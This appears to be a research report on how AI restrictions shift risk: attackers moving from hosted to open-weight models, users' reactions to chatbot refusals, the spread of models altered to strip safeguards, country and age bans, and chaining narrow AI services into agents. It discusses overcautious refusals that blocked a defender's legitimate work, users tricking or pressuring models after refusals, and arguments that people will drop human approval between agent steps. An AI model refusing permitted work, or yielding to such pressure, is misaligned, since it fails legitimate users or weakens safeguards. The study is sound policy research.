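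In July, Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and computer security, considered findings on misuse from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, along with an assessment by the NCSC. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026), he interpreted them as showing that AI was mostly improving methods attackers already used, above all researching targets and deceiving people. This work doesn't require a frontier model, and a hosted model may not refuse it because much of it resembles ordinary office work.

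The developers and the NCSC see different parts of the problem. A developer can examine how people use its own service, but not what they do with a private copy of GLM-5.3. Its reports also leave out any attackers it doesn't catch, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so those cases can't show what is typical. An agency like the NCSC hears from victims whichever model the attacker used, but victims often can't tell which model that was. Hugging Face studied its intruder closely and still did not know whether the model was a hosted one with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one without safeguards. It was neither, because OpenAI was running the models in its own tests.

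Nathan Lambert had found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. There may have been few such attacks, but if victims can seldom identify the model used against them, there would be few public attributions even if attacks were common.

### Did refusals, price or privacy drive the switch?

Hugging Face switched because the hosted models it tried first had blocked its requests. Nobody has published a comparable account of an attacker's reasons. The NCSC's statement does not show that safeguards pushed attackers towards open-weight models, because the agency gave no reason for their choice and the advantage it mentioned was cost.

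Price could explain much of why attackers use open-weight models. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost a small fraction of what Claude Opus did to run. A criminal who attacks thousands of companies and expects to fail at most of them might choose the cheaper model even if Claude never refused a request.

Privacy is harder to separate from safeguards. Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on hosted models because dedicated teams look for attackers and block them. An attacker who leaves to avoid this monitoring has switched because of a safeguard, though not because of a refusal. If the developer allowed more requests but kept the monitoring, that attacker would have no reason to come back.

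The trade in resold access also suggests that refusals are only part of the explanation. A reseller's customers still send their requests to the provider's computers, where filters and refusals normally apply. They get anonymity and perhaps a lower price. An exception would be an account from a vetted-access programme, which would be valuable to an attacker because the provider blocks fewer of its requests.

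Why attackers chose open-weight models matters when calculating the effect of a restriction. Suppose 100 attackers use these models, and 80 of them chose them because they were cheap or private. The restriction moved only the other 20 to open-weight models. Anyone who counts all 100 will greatly overestimate the substitution share and may conclude that the restriction was useless.

Several kinds of data would help show why attackers switch to open-weight models. Police who seize an attacker's computer could record which models the person used and when, and whether they switched just after a series of refusals. Researchers could compare attackers before and after a developer tightens its safeguards on a known date, as Anthropic did on 30 June. If refusals are the main cause, people who write exploits should switch to open-weight models much more often after that date than people who only want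 deceptive emails translated, because the filters rarely stop translation. If both groups switch at the same rate, price or privacy is the likelier cause. A large premium for vetted accounts in resellers' price lists would also show that attackers value having fewer refusals.

### Does restriction hurt defenders more than attackers?

Saxe argued against restriction on 1 July, two weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure. In his view, a model that finds flaws is useful to both sides, and the outcome depends on who adopts it faster and how. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check software before releasing it. They may also have more to gain, because a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants. Attackers have open-weight models that are only a few months behind, and they can remove the safety training and add training for attacks.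 He concludes that restricting hosted models mainly deprives defenders.

He proposes offering the hosted models widely and relying on monitoring and a quick response to abuse. He would also like American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He admits that this would help some attackers, but he thinks Chinese-controlled models running commands on servers throughout society are a much greater danger.

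Hugging Face soon provided an example of the harm Saxe had in mind. Other parts of his argument have held up less well. Anthropic's September report shows that some capable attackers use monitored models, so restrictions on those models can still hinder them. It is also only partly reassuring that skilled teams gain little from AI, because less skilled ones may gain a lot. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned in November that attackers could now find and exploit at scale weaknesses that organisations had previously tolerated.

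Defenders may also be slower to adopt AI than Saxe hopes. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. A defender's AI agent could mistakenly shut down a system that people depend on, while attackers lose little when their agents make mistakes. Better access to models would not remove that disadvantage.

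Lambert considered what would have happened without the restriction. In early October he wrote that if Claude Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, there would have been more attacks but no disaster, and the world would have been more or less fine. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable, had caused little visible change.

A wave of critical flaw disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October, he largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it. He now expected an expensive change in how the whole industry works with software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting catastrophe. He still thought it mattered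 that an attacker needs several things besides an exploit, and that the disclosures also meant people were finding flaws and building fixes.

GLM-5.3 arrived after Anthropic's partners had spent four to five months repairing their software with Mythos, whereas an open-weight Mythos in April would have reached attackers before those repairs. If that delay is part of why September was calm, Lambert's comparison can't show that the delay was unnecessary, and neither essay resolves this problem. But few of the flaws that Mythos found in open-source software had been repaired by September, so the delay can explain only part of the calm.

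This head start is the best argument for restriction, provided that defenders use it to make repairs. In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* added that safeguards for such a model must be strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to let defenders work. Until developers have such safeguards, vetted access can restore much of the lost ability to defenders without giving it to attackers. Saxe's main objection is much weaker if approval is quick and reaches small firms as well as large ones. The programmes did not yet meet both conditions in late 2026.

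A restriction also achieves less when open-weight models can already do the restricted task. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, no open-weight model came close to it at writing exploits, so attackers who couldn't get it had to use much weaker models. In July, by contrast, GLM-5.2 could analyse an attack log well, so an attacker who was refused help with that task could switch to it, just as Hugging Face did. Refusing Hugging Face therefore delayed a defender for little benefit. Developers could test the leading open-weight models every few months and relax their filters for defensive work that those models already do well. Some attackers who would have given up after a refusal would then get help, but on a service where the developer can still detect them and close their accounts.

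## How refusals affect which chatbot people use

When a chatbot refuses a request, an ordinary user can switch to another model, as Hugging Face did, but researchers know little about how often this happens.

Discussions of risk shifting often conflate three possible effects of a refusal: preference, switching and migration. Suppose a chatbot declines to write a torture scene for a novelist. If the novelist dislikes the refusal but does nothing about it, the effect is only on preference. If the novelist takes that one scene to another model and returns to the first for the next chapter, that is switching. If the novelist leaves the first chatbot for good, that is migration.

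A user who switches takes a single request to another provider, while one who migrates takes all later requests there too, including those that the first provider would have refused or noticed through its monitoring. A developer could annoy nearly everyone it refuses and still shift very little risk if most of them stay.

### How much people dislike refusals

Dislike is the easiest of the three to measure. The website Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) shows visitors two models' answers to the same request and lets them vote for the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, leaving out longer conversations, in which people might have reworded a request after a refusal.

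Pasch searched for phrases such as "I cannot" to find refusals, then sorted 3,500 of the answers from the resulting pairs by hand. He separated refusals on ethical grounds, which include law and safety, from those on technical grounds, such as a model's lack of access to current prices. Answers that carry a warning but still attempt the task did not count as refusals. He then trained a program on these examples. It sorted 88 percent of a test set correctly, and when he ran it on all the answers, it found 2,655 ethical refusals, under 3 percent of the total.

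| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4 percent of comparisons with normal answers. Answers with an ethical warning won 27 percent, so people mind ethical commentary much less if they also get what they asked for.

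Among ethical refusals, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher. The same increase in how closely the refusal matched the subject of the request was associated with a rise of 1.6 points. But Pasch counted an answer as a refusal even if it offered a lawful alternative, so longer refusals may have done better because they were more useful rather than more polite.

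People were also a little more forgiving of refusals when the request was plainly harmful. Refusals won 11 percent of the time when an automatic filter had flagged the request and 7 percent when it had not. They won 15 percent of the time when the request was about illegal acts. The filter had flagged only 30 percent of the requests that drew an ethical refusal, and the rest included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Much of the dislike that Pasch measured therefore comes from people who posed little danger. If they switched chatbots, little risk would shift with them unless they later asked for something worse.

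### What people do straight after a refusal

Voting on Arena takes little effort, and visitors already have a second answer in front of them. But most people who get a refusal have to decide what to do next. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether they send the same chatbot another message, which is one part of that decision.

People who make risky requests are more likely to stop after one message whatever the reply, so simply comparing refused users with others overstates the effect of refusals. Users refused by Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but most of that gap disappeared once Kireyev compared similar requests. His method relies on chatbots choosing their words partly at random, which means a model may refuse a request in one conversation and fulfil it in another. For example, GPT-4-Turbo received the same request for a cartoon synopsis, word for word,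 in ten conversations and refused it in nine.

Kireyev had enough data for 13 samples, each made up of one model's conversations from one source. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, he found no clear effect. The largest drop, 17 points, was for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, compared with 10 points for the January 2024 version. The conversations come from two free research sites that attracted enthusiasts and testers, so the figures may not hold for the general public.

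Many of those who continued had not accepted the refusal. Excluding blank messages, 58 percent of replies to a refusal repeated or reworded the request, and another 20 percent tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. After an answer, only 6.5 percent of replies contained such tactics. Some of these attempts succeed, which is a sign of residual use, so a user who stays after a refusal isn't necessarily a good result for a developer worried about misuse.

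It is harder to tell what users did if they stopped after a refusal. They may have given up, gone to another chatbot or opened a new conversation with the same one. Kireyev describes a user who sent GPT-4-Turbo the same request twice in one month. The model refused once and answered once, and the user abandoned only the conversation with the refusal. That conversation counts as a loss in the data, although the user also used the model at another time that month.

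The closest thing to evidence on migration in Kireyev's paper is a 2020 study of a banking chatbot by Li and colleagues. About 45 percent of the people who abandoned that chatbot for the long term did so after a single failed exchange, so people can evidently lose patience quickly. But the failures were not refusals on ethical grounds, and the figure covers only those who left, so it doesn't show how often a failure leads people to leave. It would also be 45 percent if 1,000 people had met a failure and only 20 had left, nine of them after the first one.

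### Choosing another model for a risky request

Economists use discrete choice models to estimate how people would move between products. These models give each option a score for its appeal to the average person, then add a random amount for each person's taste. Each person chooses the option with the highest total. In the most common version, the share of people who choose an option is *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the options. Researchers infer the scores from real choices. For example, if one chatbot wins 73 percent of its decided votes against another, its score must be one point higher.

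In a hypothetical example, a person with a risky request can use a hosted model, which scores 2, use a weaker open-weight model, which scores 1, or give up, which scores 0. A refusal lowers a model's score by 3. Some people still choose a model that refuses because they hope to persuade it to comply.

| Policy | Use the hosted model | Use the open-weight model | Give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer | 67% | 24% | 9% |
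| Only the hosted model refuses | 9% | 67% | 24% |
| Both refuse | 24% | 9% | 67% |

When only the hosted model refuses, it loses 58 percent of all users in the example. The substitution share, which is the fraction of those lost users who go to the open-weight model, is nearly three quarters.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LMArena votes to estimate a model of how users choose between chatbots and between safe and risky requests. They found that proprietary models give better answers and have larger market shares than open-source ones but refuse more often. These refusals leave the market for risky requests to open-source models, which can compete there despite their lower quality.

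They also considered a rule that would make all models follow the same refusal policy. It could increase the market share of the proprietary models, since the open ones would lose their only advantage with these users. In the example, the hosted model has 73 percent of the people who use either model, whether both answer or both refuse. The choice of uniform policy therefore makes little difference to competition, but it matters a great deal for safety. If the government can enforce the policy on open-weight models, 91 percent of people go on to use a model under the lenient policy and 33 percent under the strict one.

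These estimates come from votes on LMArena, where people can switch models without opening a second account, paying for it or installing anything. The votes therefore show what people would choose if switching took no money or effort. The open-weight models on the site also run on servers, so a vote for one doesn't show that the voter would run a private, unmonitored copy.

Qualities besides willingness to answer also affect which chatbot people choose. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) also used LMArena comparisons and found that people differ mainly in their taste for style, such as tone, length and formatting. Someone who likes how a chatbot writes may put up with an occasional refusal.

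### Where users go and how many chatbots they already use

The simple formula also assumes that people who leave one option spread over the others in proportion to how popular those already were, which real users don't always do. Economists describe the actual pattern with diversion ratios. When a product disappears or gets worse, its diversion ratio to a particular rival is the fraction of its lost customers who switch to that rival. Adding up the ratios for every rival gives the substitution share.

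In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) looked for such patterns on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers and apps send requests to hundreds of models. He tracked daily use of 249 models from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama did not visibly change. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of the comparable models lost users, so the release seems to have attracted new demand.

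These ratios come from responses to a new product and could be different for refusals, which take something away. Still, the Claude result gives reason to doubt that refused users would spread across the whole market. Many might first try another model from the same company, with similar safeguards.

Fradkin also found that two popular programming tools and two apps for chatting with fictional characters each used several models at once. He had only totals for each app, so he could not tell whether individuals were mixing models or different people had each settled on one. OpenRouter's figures also leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT through its own website or app.

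For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 and weighted the results to represent all adult users in the United States. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent of them and Gemini for 25 percent. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43 percent used different assistants for different kinds of task. Claude, for example, was the main assistant for 7 percent of users overall but for 33 percent for programming.

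For many people, switching after a refusal takes a few seconds because they already have another chatbot they know how to use. Migration is harder. Zou points out that an assistant accumulates a person's past conversations, preferences and files, which anyone who leaves must move or do without. Switching is therefore probably much more common than migration, although she did not ask what people do after a refusal.

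Her figures also suggest that an ordinary user would go to another hosted service, since all eight assistants in the survey are hosted. If a ChatGPT user takes a refused request to Gemini, it goes to another large company with its own safeguards. The relative harm may then be close to one, or lower if Gemini refuses too. It could be much higher if the user goes to a model that someone has altered to refuse less.

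### The supply of models altered to refuse less

Models with weakened safeguards are plentiful. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face's public collection for names and descriptions that suggested this kind of change. By 9 September 2025 he had found 8,608 repositories, the folders in which people publish models. New ones appeared fastest in the second half of 2024, and growth had slowed by the summer of 2025. His search terms included "roleplay", so the total may include some models that nobody had altered to weaken their safeguards.

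He tested 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe requests about subjects such as fraud, disinformation and evading regulations. The altered models complied, at least in part, with 80.0 percent of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2 percent. The number of parameters made no consistent difference. The most common size was about 8 billion parameters, and a model of that size fits on a good home graphics card.

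Sokhansanj measured whether the models complied, and a compliant answer can be useless, so the gap does not mean that an altered model is four times as harmful. Some of his requests tested rules specific to China, such as those on social stability, and would be lawful elsewhere. His comparison was with other open-weight models. Someone who leaves a frontier model for a much smaller altered one gets fewer refusals but usually less capable help.

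The number of altered models is not a reliable count of people who left hosted chatbots because of refusals. Supply tended to jump after the release of new open-weight models, which gave people more to alter. If refusals by hosted chatbots were the main cause, one would expect supply to jump after those chatbots became stricter. A few enthusiasts also produced much of the total, and a single account had published 1,593 of the repositories.

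Downloads are a better guide to demand, though still a poor one. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of the altered models, but had no figures for about a tenth of the repositories. One person may download the same model many times, for instance whenever a rented computer starts afresh, and others may download a model and never use it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single standard model, had 38.4 million downloads at the time, about as many as all the altered models combined.

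The supply of models altered to stop refusing requests has kept growing. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one common method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, published by Michigan Public. By then, altering a model had also become much easier and no longer required an expert.

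NPR had only anecdotes about who uses these models. Several people on X had written that they used them to make pornography. Someone in a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State group claimed to have used one to research a bombing. NPR's interviewees also mentioned legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

One of the anecdotes does involve a refusal. On a cybercriminal forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended a program that removes them. This is how risk shifting would begin, but NPR does not report whether the first user took the advice.

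Privacy, which Hugging Face also valued, is another reason to run a model at home. In a choice experiment, Zou found that users would pay about $11 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, and more for sensitive tasks. The experiment did not include refusals, so it can't show whether privacy or refusals matter more to users.

### Does closing access push people out of sight?

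Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative drives people from auditable services to ones that nobody can audit. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is mainly concerned with countries that lack the computers to train their own models and would depend on foreign companies if open-weight models became unavailable.

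Some of his evidence is about chip smuggling. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that organisations with a lot of money at stake will evade export controls. Someone whose request a chatbot has refused usually has much less at stake and may drop the subject. But switching to another chatbot is free and legal, so the comparison could either overstate or understate how often people switch after a refusal.

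Gomes also cites a survey of 302 security leaders by the research company Gartner, in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is closer to the behaviour of individuals, but it concerns bans by employers rather than refusals by chatbots. Employees who keep using ChatGPT at work despite a ban are an example of residual use, not of a move to a less safe model. The 69 percent is also a share of organisations rather than employees, so one employee breaking the ban would be enough to put a company of thousands in that group.

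The rest of his evidence on this point is about supply. He cites the more than two million public models on Hugging Face and programs that make it easy to run them at home. None of it concerns people whom a model has refused. His argument may still be right for some of them. He predicts that supervised alternatives would keep more users in view, but not those set on avoiding oversight, which is a useful distinction. Zou's survey suggests that ordinary users already have such alternatives in other hosted assistants.

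Researchers have documented that people dislike refusals and that less restricted models are easy to get, but they have done little to measure how many people switch to those models after a refusal. Kireyev's November 2026 study comes closest, but it doesn't track people after they leave the conversation. A developer who assumes that 10 or 70 percent of ordinary users would switch is still guessing.

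A marketplace such as OpenRouter could measure the effect of refusals better, because it handles the same customer's requests to many models. It could find near-identical requests that one model, by chance, refused for some customers and answered for others. It could then compare how many customers in each group sent the request to a different model within the hour, to measure switching, and how many still used the first model three months later, to measure migration. Customers who moved to a private copy of a model would disappear from the records, but if refused customers left the marketplace more often than the others, researchers would at least know how many people to look for.

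## Blocking users by country or age: ChatGPT in Italy, Character.AI and age-checked websites

Researchers rarely see what a person does after a chatbot refuses a single request. They can learn more when a restriction shuts out a whole group on a known date, because they can compare the group's behavior before and after that date, and with the behavior of people who kept access.

| Restriction | Who lost access | Start | Possible comparison group | What researchers have measured |
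|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Everyone in the country | 1 April 2023 | People in nearby countries | Programmers' output, interest in tools that hide a user's location |
| Open-ended chat on Character.AI | Users under 18 | 25 November 2025 | Users who had just turned 18 | Mainly users' own accounts |
| Age-checked pornography sites in the US | Minors, and adults unwilling to prove their age | 1 January 2023, then state by state | States without such a law | Google searches |

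### ChatGPT in Italy, spring 2023

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. Fortune (2023) reported that the service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI met the authority's conditions. According to the German broadcaster DW, the changes included more information about how ChatGPT processes data, a way for users to keep their conversations out of training, and age checks to protect children under 13.

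Within three weeks of the block, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) had a first estimate of its effect on programmers. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* uses records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare about 1,800 users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France. Subtracting the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy removes the effect of anything that affected all three countries, such as the approach of Easter. On the first two working days of the block, users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to publish a new version of a program. After that, the rate returned to normal.

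That figure looks large partly because only about 2 percent of these users published such a release on a typical day. Their total activity on GitHub did not clearly fall. A year later the same economists replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to be active in the first two working days after the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing them down.

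Bonabi, Bana and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *Beyond Code* (2025). They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and found that Italians' output was 6.4 percent lower during the block and normal afterwards. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2 percent. They attribute the disagreement to Kreitmeir and Raschky's short window of four working days on each side of the ban. But they also found a fall of 8.7 percent in the first week alone, so the short window can't be the whole explanation.

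If output fell, some programmers must have gone without ChatGPT for a while and found nothing as good. If it didn't, programmers may have switched to something else, got around the block or never relied much on ChatGPT.

There is better evidence that some people evaded the block. The simplest way was a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere so that the user appears to be there. On Monday 3 April, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point scale than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected from searches in other EU countries. Over the whole week they were 21 points higher. The number of Italians using unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, also rose by about 9 percent.

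People who got back to ChatGPT this way were an example of residual use, and OpenAI's safeguards still applied to them. But OpenAI could still collect their data, which the authority had wanted to stop. Some may have ended up with less privacy than before. VPNs, especially free ones, can carry their own privacy and security risks, as George Ford notes in a paper for the Phoenix Center, an American think tank.

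It is less clear how many people switched to another product. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible in Italy. More convincingly, Bonabi and colleagues checked the launch dates and found that Bard reached the EU only in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, was available throughout. To test whether programmers had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in languages that Copilot fully supports with projects in languages it doesn't. Output fell by 5.2 percent in the first group and 8.5 percent in the second. They consider these results similar, and the gap is small enough to be chance. A few programmers switching to Copilot could also explain it, so the test rules out a large move but not a modest one.

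When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, Italians had few alternatives. By June 2026, most of the Americans in Zou's survey had tried a second assistant. A similar block today would probably lead more people to switch assistants and fewer to use VPNs.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people chat with more than 10 million user-created fictional characters. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. The announcement followed several lawsuits accusing the company of endangering children (Nolan's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025)). Until the ban took full effect on 25 November, the company limited minors' chats, at first to two hours a day (MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025)).

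The company kept teenagers on the platform by offering them other things to do. They can make videos and streams with the characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The technology site Dataconomy reported that they also got a new feature called Stories, which the company described as "a guided way to create and explore fiction". Stories may be a fair replacement for a teenager who mainly wanted to invent plots, but it is a poor one for somebody who wanted a companion to talk to. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of how people react when companion chatbots change or disappear, makes a related point about bans on romantic chat, which may leave a user able to reach the character but not to continue the relationship on the same terms.

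Users' accounts describe both harm and benefit. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user recalls telling a character during role play that they were underage, and the character continued with sexual language. Another user objects that many teenagers come to these apps for comfort, creativity and help through hard moments, and a third would prefer sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. If the chats did help some teenagers through hard moments, those teenagers lost protection when the chats ended, which a narrower restriction on sexual content might have avoided.

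It is unclear where the teenagers went. Some may have given up chatbots, and others may have taken the same conversations to ChatGPT or to a companion app with fewer safeguards. Character.AI's website had about 184 million visits a month when the ban began, according to Jones's *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, but that figure covers users of all ages, and a fall would not show where users had gone.

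Others may have stayed by lying about their age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, describes the service's age limits as weakly enforced and easy to evade with a false birth date. This probably refers to the older checks, because the study mentions the ban as still to come. To enforce the ban, the company planned to identify minors from their conversations, their behaviour on the platform and linked social media accounts, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. The day after the announcement, Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates had praised the ban but that the age checks were raising questions.

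This ban is harder to study than the Italian block. It applied across countries, so researchers can't compare one country with its neighbours, and the two-hour limit makes its starting date less clear. They could instead survey people who were 17 or 18 and using Character.AI in October 2025. The two groups would be alike in most ways, but only the 17-year-olds lost their chats. If 30 percent of the 17-year-olds had taken up another companion app by January, against 10 percent of the 18-year-olds, the ban would probably account for the 20-point difference.

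### Age checks on pornography sites

Researchers have measured switching best on pornographic websites that must check visitors' ages. Since January 2023, Louisiana has required websites with more than a third pornographic content to verify that visitors are adults. By January 2026, 25 American states had active laws of this kind, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld Texas's law in June 2025.

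The country's two largest pornography sites responded differently. Pornhub checked ages in Louisiana and withdrew from almost every other state that passed such a law. XVideos, based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws and stayed open to everyone. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to see whether people moved from one site to the other. Its hypotheses were registered in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later.

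No single state is a good comparison for Louisiana, so the study used synthetic control, a method that compares a place with a mix of other places. The mix is weighted to behave like Louisiana before the law. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the weights. For Pornhub searches, the mix was 31 percent Alabama, 16 percent Oklahoma, 15 percent Maryland, 15 percent Illinois and 13 percent Delaware, with small amounts of five other states. After the law took effect, these searches averaged 35 points lower in Louisiana than in the mix, on Google's 100-point scale.

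To combine many states with different starting dates, they used a more general version of the method, which estimates what each state would have done from trends in the states without a law. Over the first three months, it gave these results:

| Search term | Change compared with the estimate without a law |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +4.3% |

The team then repeated the analysis in 800 ways for each term, varying choices such as the starting date and the version of synthetic control. The result had the same direction in at least 98 percent of the runs for three of the terms and in 81 percent for VPNs. All the exceptions came from runs that counted from the day a state passed its law instead of the day the law took effect.

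The percentage changes for the two sites are similar in size, but Pornhub lost more searches than XVideos gained because it had started with about three times as many. Suppose there were 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos. Pornhub loses 153 and XVideos gains 48, so the total falls from 400 to 295. The net reduction is about two thirds of Pornhub's loss, as Lang and colleagues also calculate. If all the new XVideos searches came from former Pornhub users, the substitution share was about 31 percent.

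The true share could well be higher. The two sites have only about 40 percent of the market, and the rise in searches for "porn" suggests that some people were looking for other sites. Using a VPN to return to Pornhub counts as residual use, but Google may record those users' searches in another state, which would make the fall in searches look larger than it was.

Louisiana's age-check system told the website only that a visitor was over 18, while most later states required more personal information and lost access to Pornhub altogether. Yet searches for Pornhub fell by 35 points in Louisiana, about the same as the 34-point average for all the states. Many people apparently avoided even a fairly private check, or did not trust it to be private. AI companies that plan to verify users' ages or identities may likewise lose some of the adults they mean to keep.

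VPNs get around nearly all of these checks. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), an audit of age verification in Europe, tested 154 pornography sites through two commercial VPNs, with the visitor appearing to be in places that don't require age checks. One site blocked both VPNs, and two checked ages wherever the visitor appeared to be. VPNs probably also get around nationwide laws such as Britain's, in force since July 2025, because users can appear to be in another country.

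Searches are an imperfect measure of visits, because people can also use a bookmark or type in the address. Worldwide, searches for the two sites correlated closely with visits (0.81 and 0.84). But companies that complied with the laws have reported losing 80 percent or more of their traffic, much more than the 51 percent fall in searches.

A more serious problem is that Google Trends does not report searchers' ages, although the laws are meant to protect minors. If minors made 40 of the 400 searches in the example, the entire net fall of 105 could have come from adults who did not want to prove their age. Ford suspects something like this because he thinks minors are especially good at using VPNs. But minors may instead be easier to deter than adults, since a curious 12-year-old may give up at the first obstacle.

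Even an exact count of minors' visits would not measure harm. Most research on pornography and adolescents is correlational, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't establish how much harm a visit does. Their study also doesn't compare what minors see on the two sites. In the example, Pornhub loses 153 searches and XVideos gains 48. If harm were proportional to searches and nobody moved to other sites, the laws would have increased total harm only if each XVideos search did more than about three times as much harm as each Pornhub search.

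## Narrow AI systems combined into agents

A person who loses access to an AI model may be able to do the same work by connecting several limited products, even if every developer's restrictions hold.

In a harmless example, a cycling club with four AI systems wants a web page that shows every Friday whether Sunday's route will be dry.

| System | What it does | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Turns a goal into a list of steps | Look anything up or write code |
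| Search tool | Finds documents and data on the web | Decide what to look for |
| Code writer | Writes a program from an exact description | Run the program |
| Scheduler | Runs a program at set times and passes on the result | Write or change a program |

The planner lists the steps, the search tool finds a free weather service, the code writer produces a program that copies the forecast to the page, and the scheduler runs it each Friday. In the fifth week the weather service moves its data to a new address and the program fails. The scheduler sends the error message to the planner, which starts a new search and then a repair without anyone in the club having to do anything.

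None of the four systems could run this project alone. The club added only a short program that passes each output to the next system and returns errors to the planner. The code writer still can't run programs, but its developer can't rely on that limit to keep the code from running, because the scheduler will run it. Withdrawing the search tool wouldn't achieve much either if the club could find another one in an afternoon.

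Errors accumulate in combined systems. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, a ten-step task succeeds only 60 percent of the time. If a check after every step catches each failure and allows one retry, the figure rises to about 98 percent. Combined systems therefore work best on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming.

### Many bounded services or one general agent

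The idea of combining limited systems to get general ability predates today's agents. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, and argued against the common picture of advanced AI as one powerful agent with its own goals. A translation system, for example, might work better with a deep knowledge of chemistry and history, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. Developing new AI systems would be one of the services, so the collection could grow to cover any task people wanted.

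Drexler meant the collection to be broadly capable. "Comprehensive" in the name is equivalent to "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task. The structure was supposed to provide safety, because people could control what information and computing power each service received even if they didn't understand how it worked inside. Drexler also warned that connected services might start to behave like an agent nobody had designed, and that they could help people with bad intentions.

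Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives reasons to expect that people won't keep such services under close control. A tool AI, such as a map program that suggests a route, provides information and leaves the acting to people, while an agent AI acts by itself. Branwen expects customers to prefer agents because they want directions only in order to get somewhere. A person who approves every step also slows the system down. If approval takes half the time of each decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace. Eventually the person may do more harm than good. From about 2007, human-computer chess teams increasingly lost through human mistakes, some as trivial as a wrong click.

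Branwen also argues that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent, because the system can choose which data to examine and how long to work on a problem. An agent can always confine itself to answering questions, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool.

In the cycling club, the short program passed each result from one system to the next. A member doing this by hand might have noticed a step that made no sense. Drexler's design depends on control at these connections between systems, but if Branwen is right, owners will want to remove people from them.

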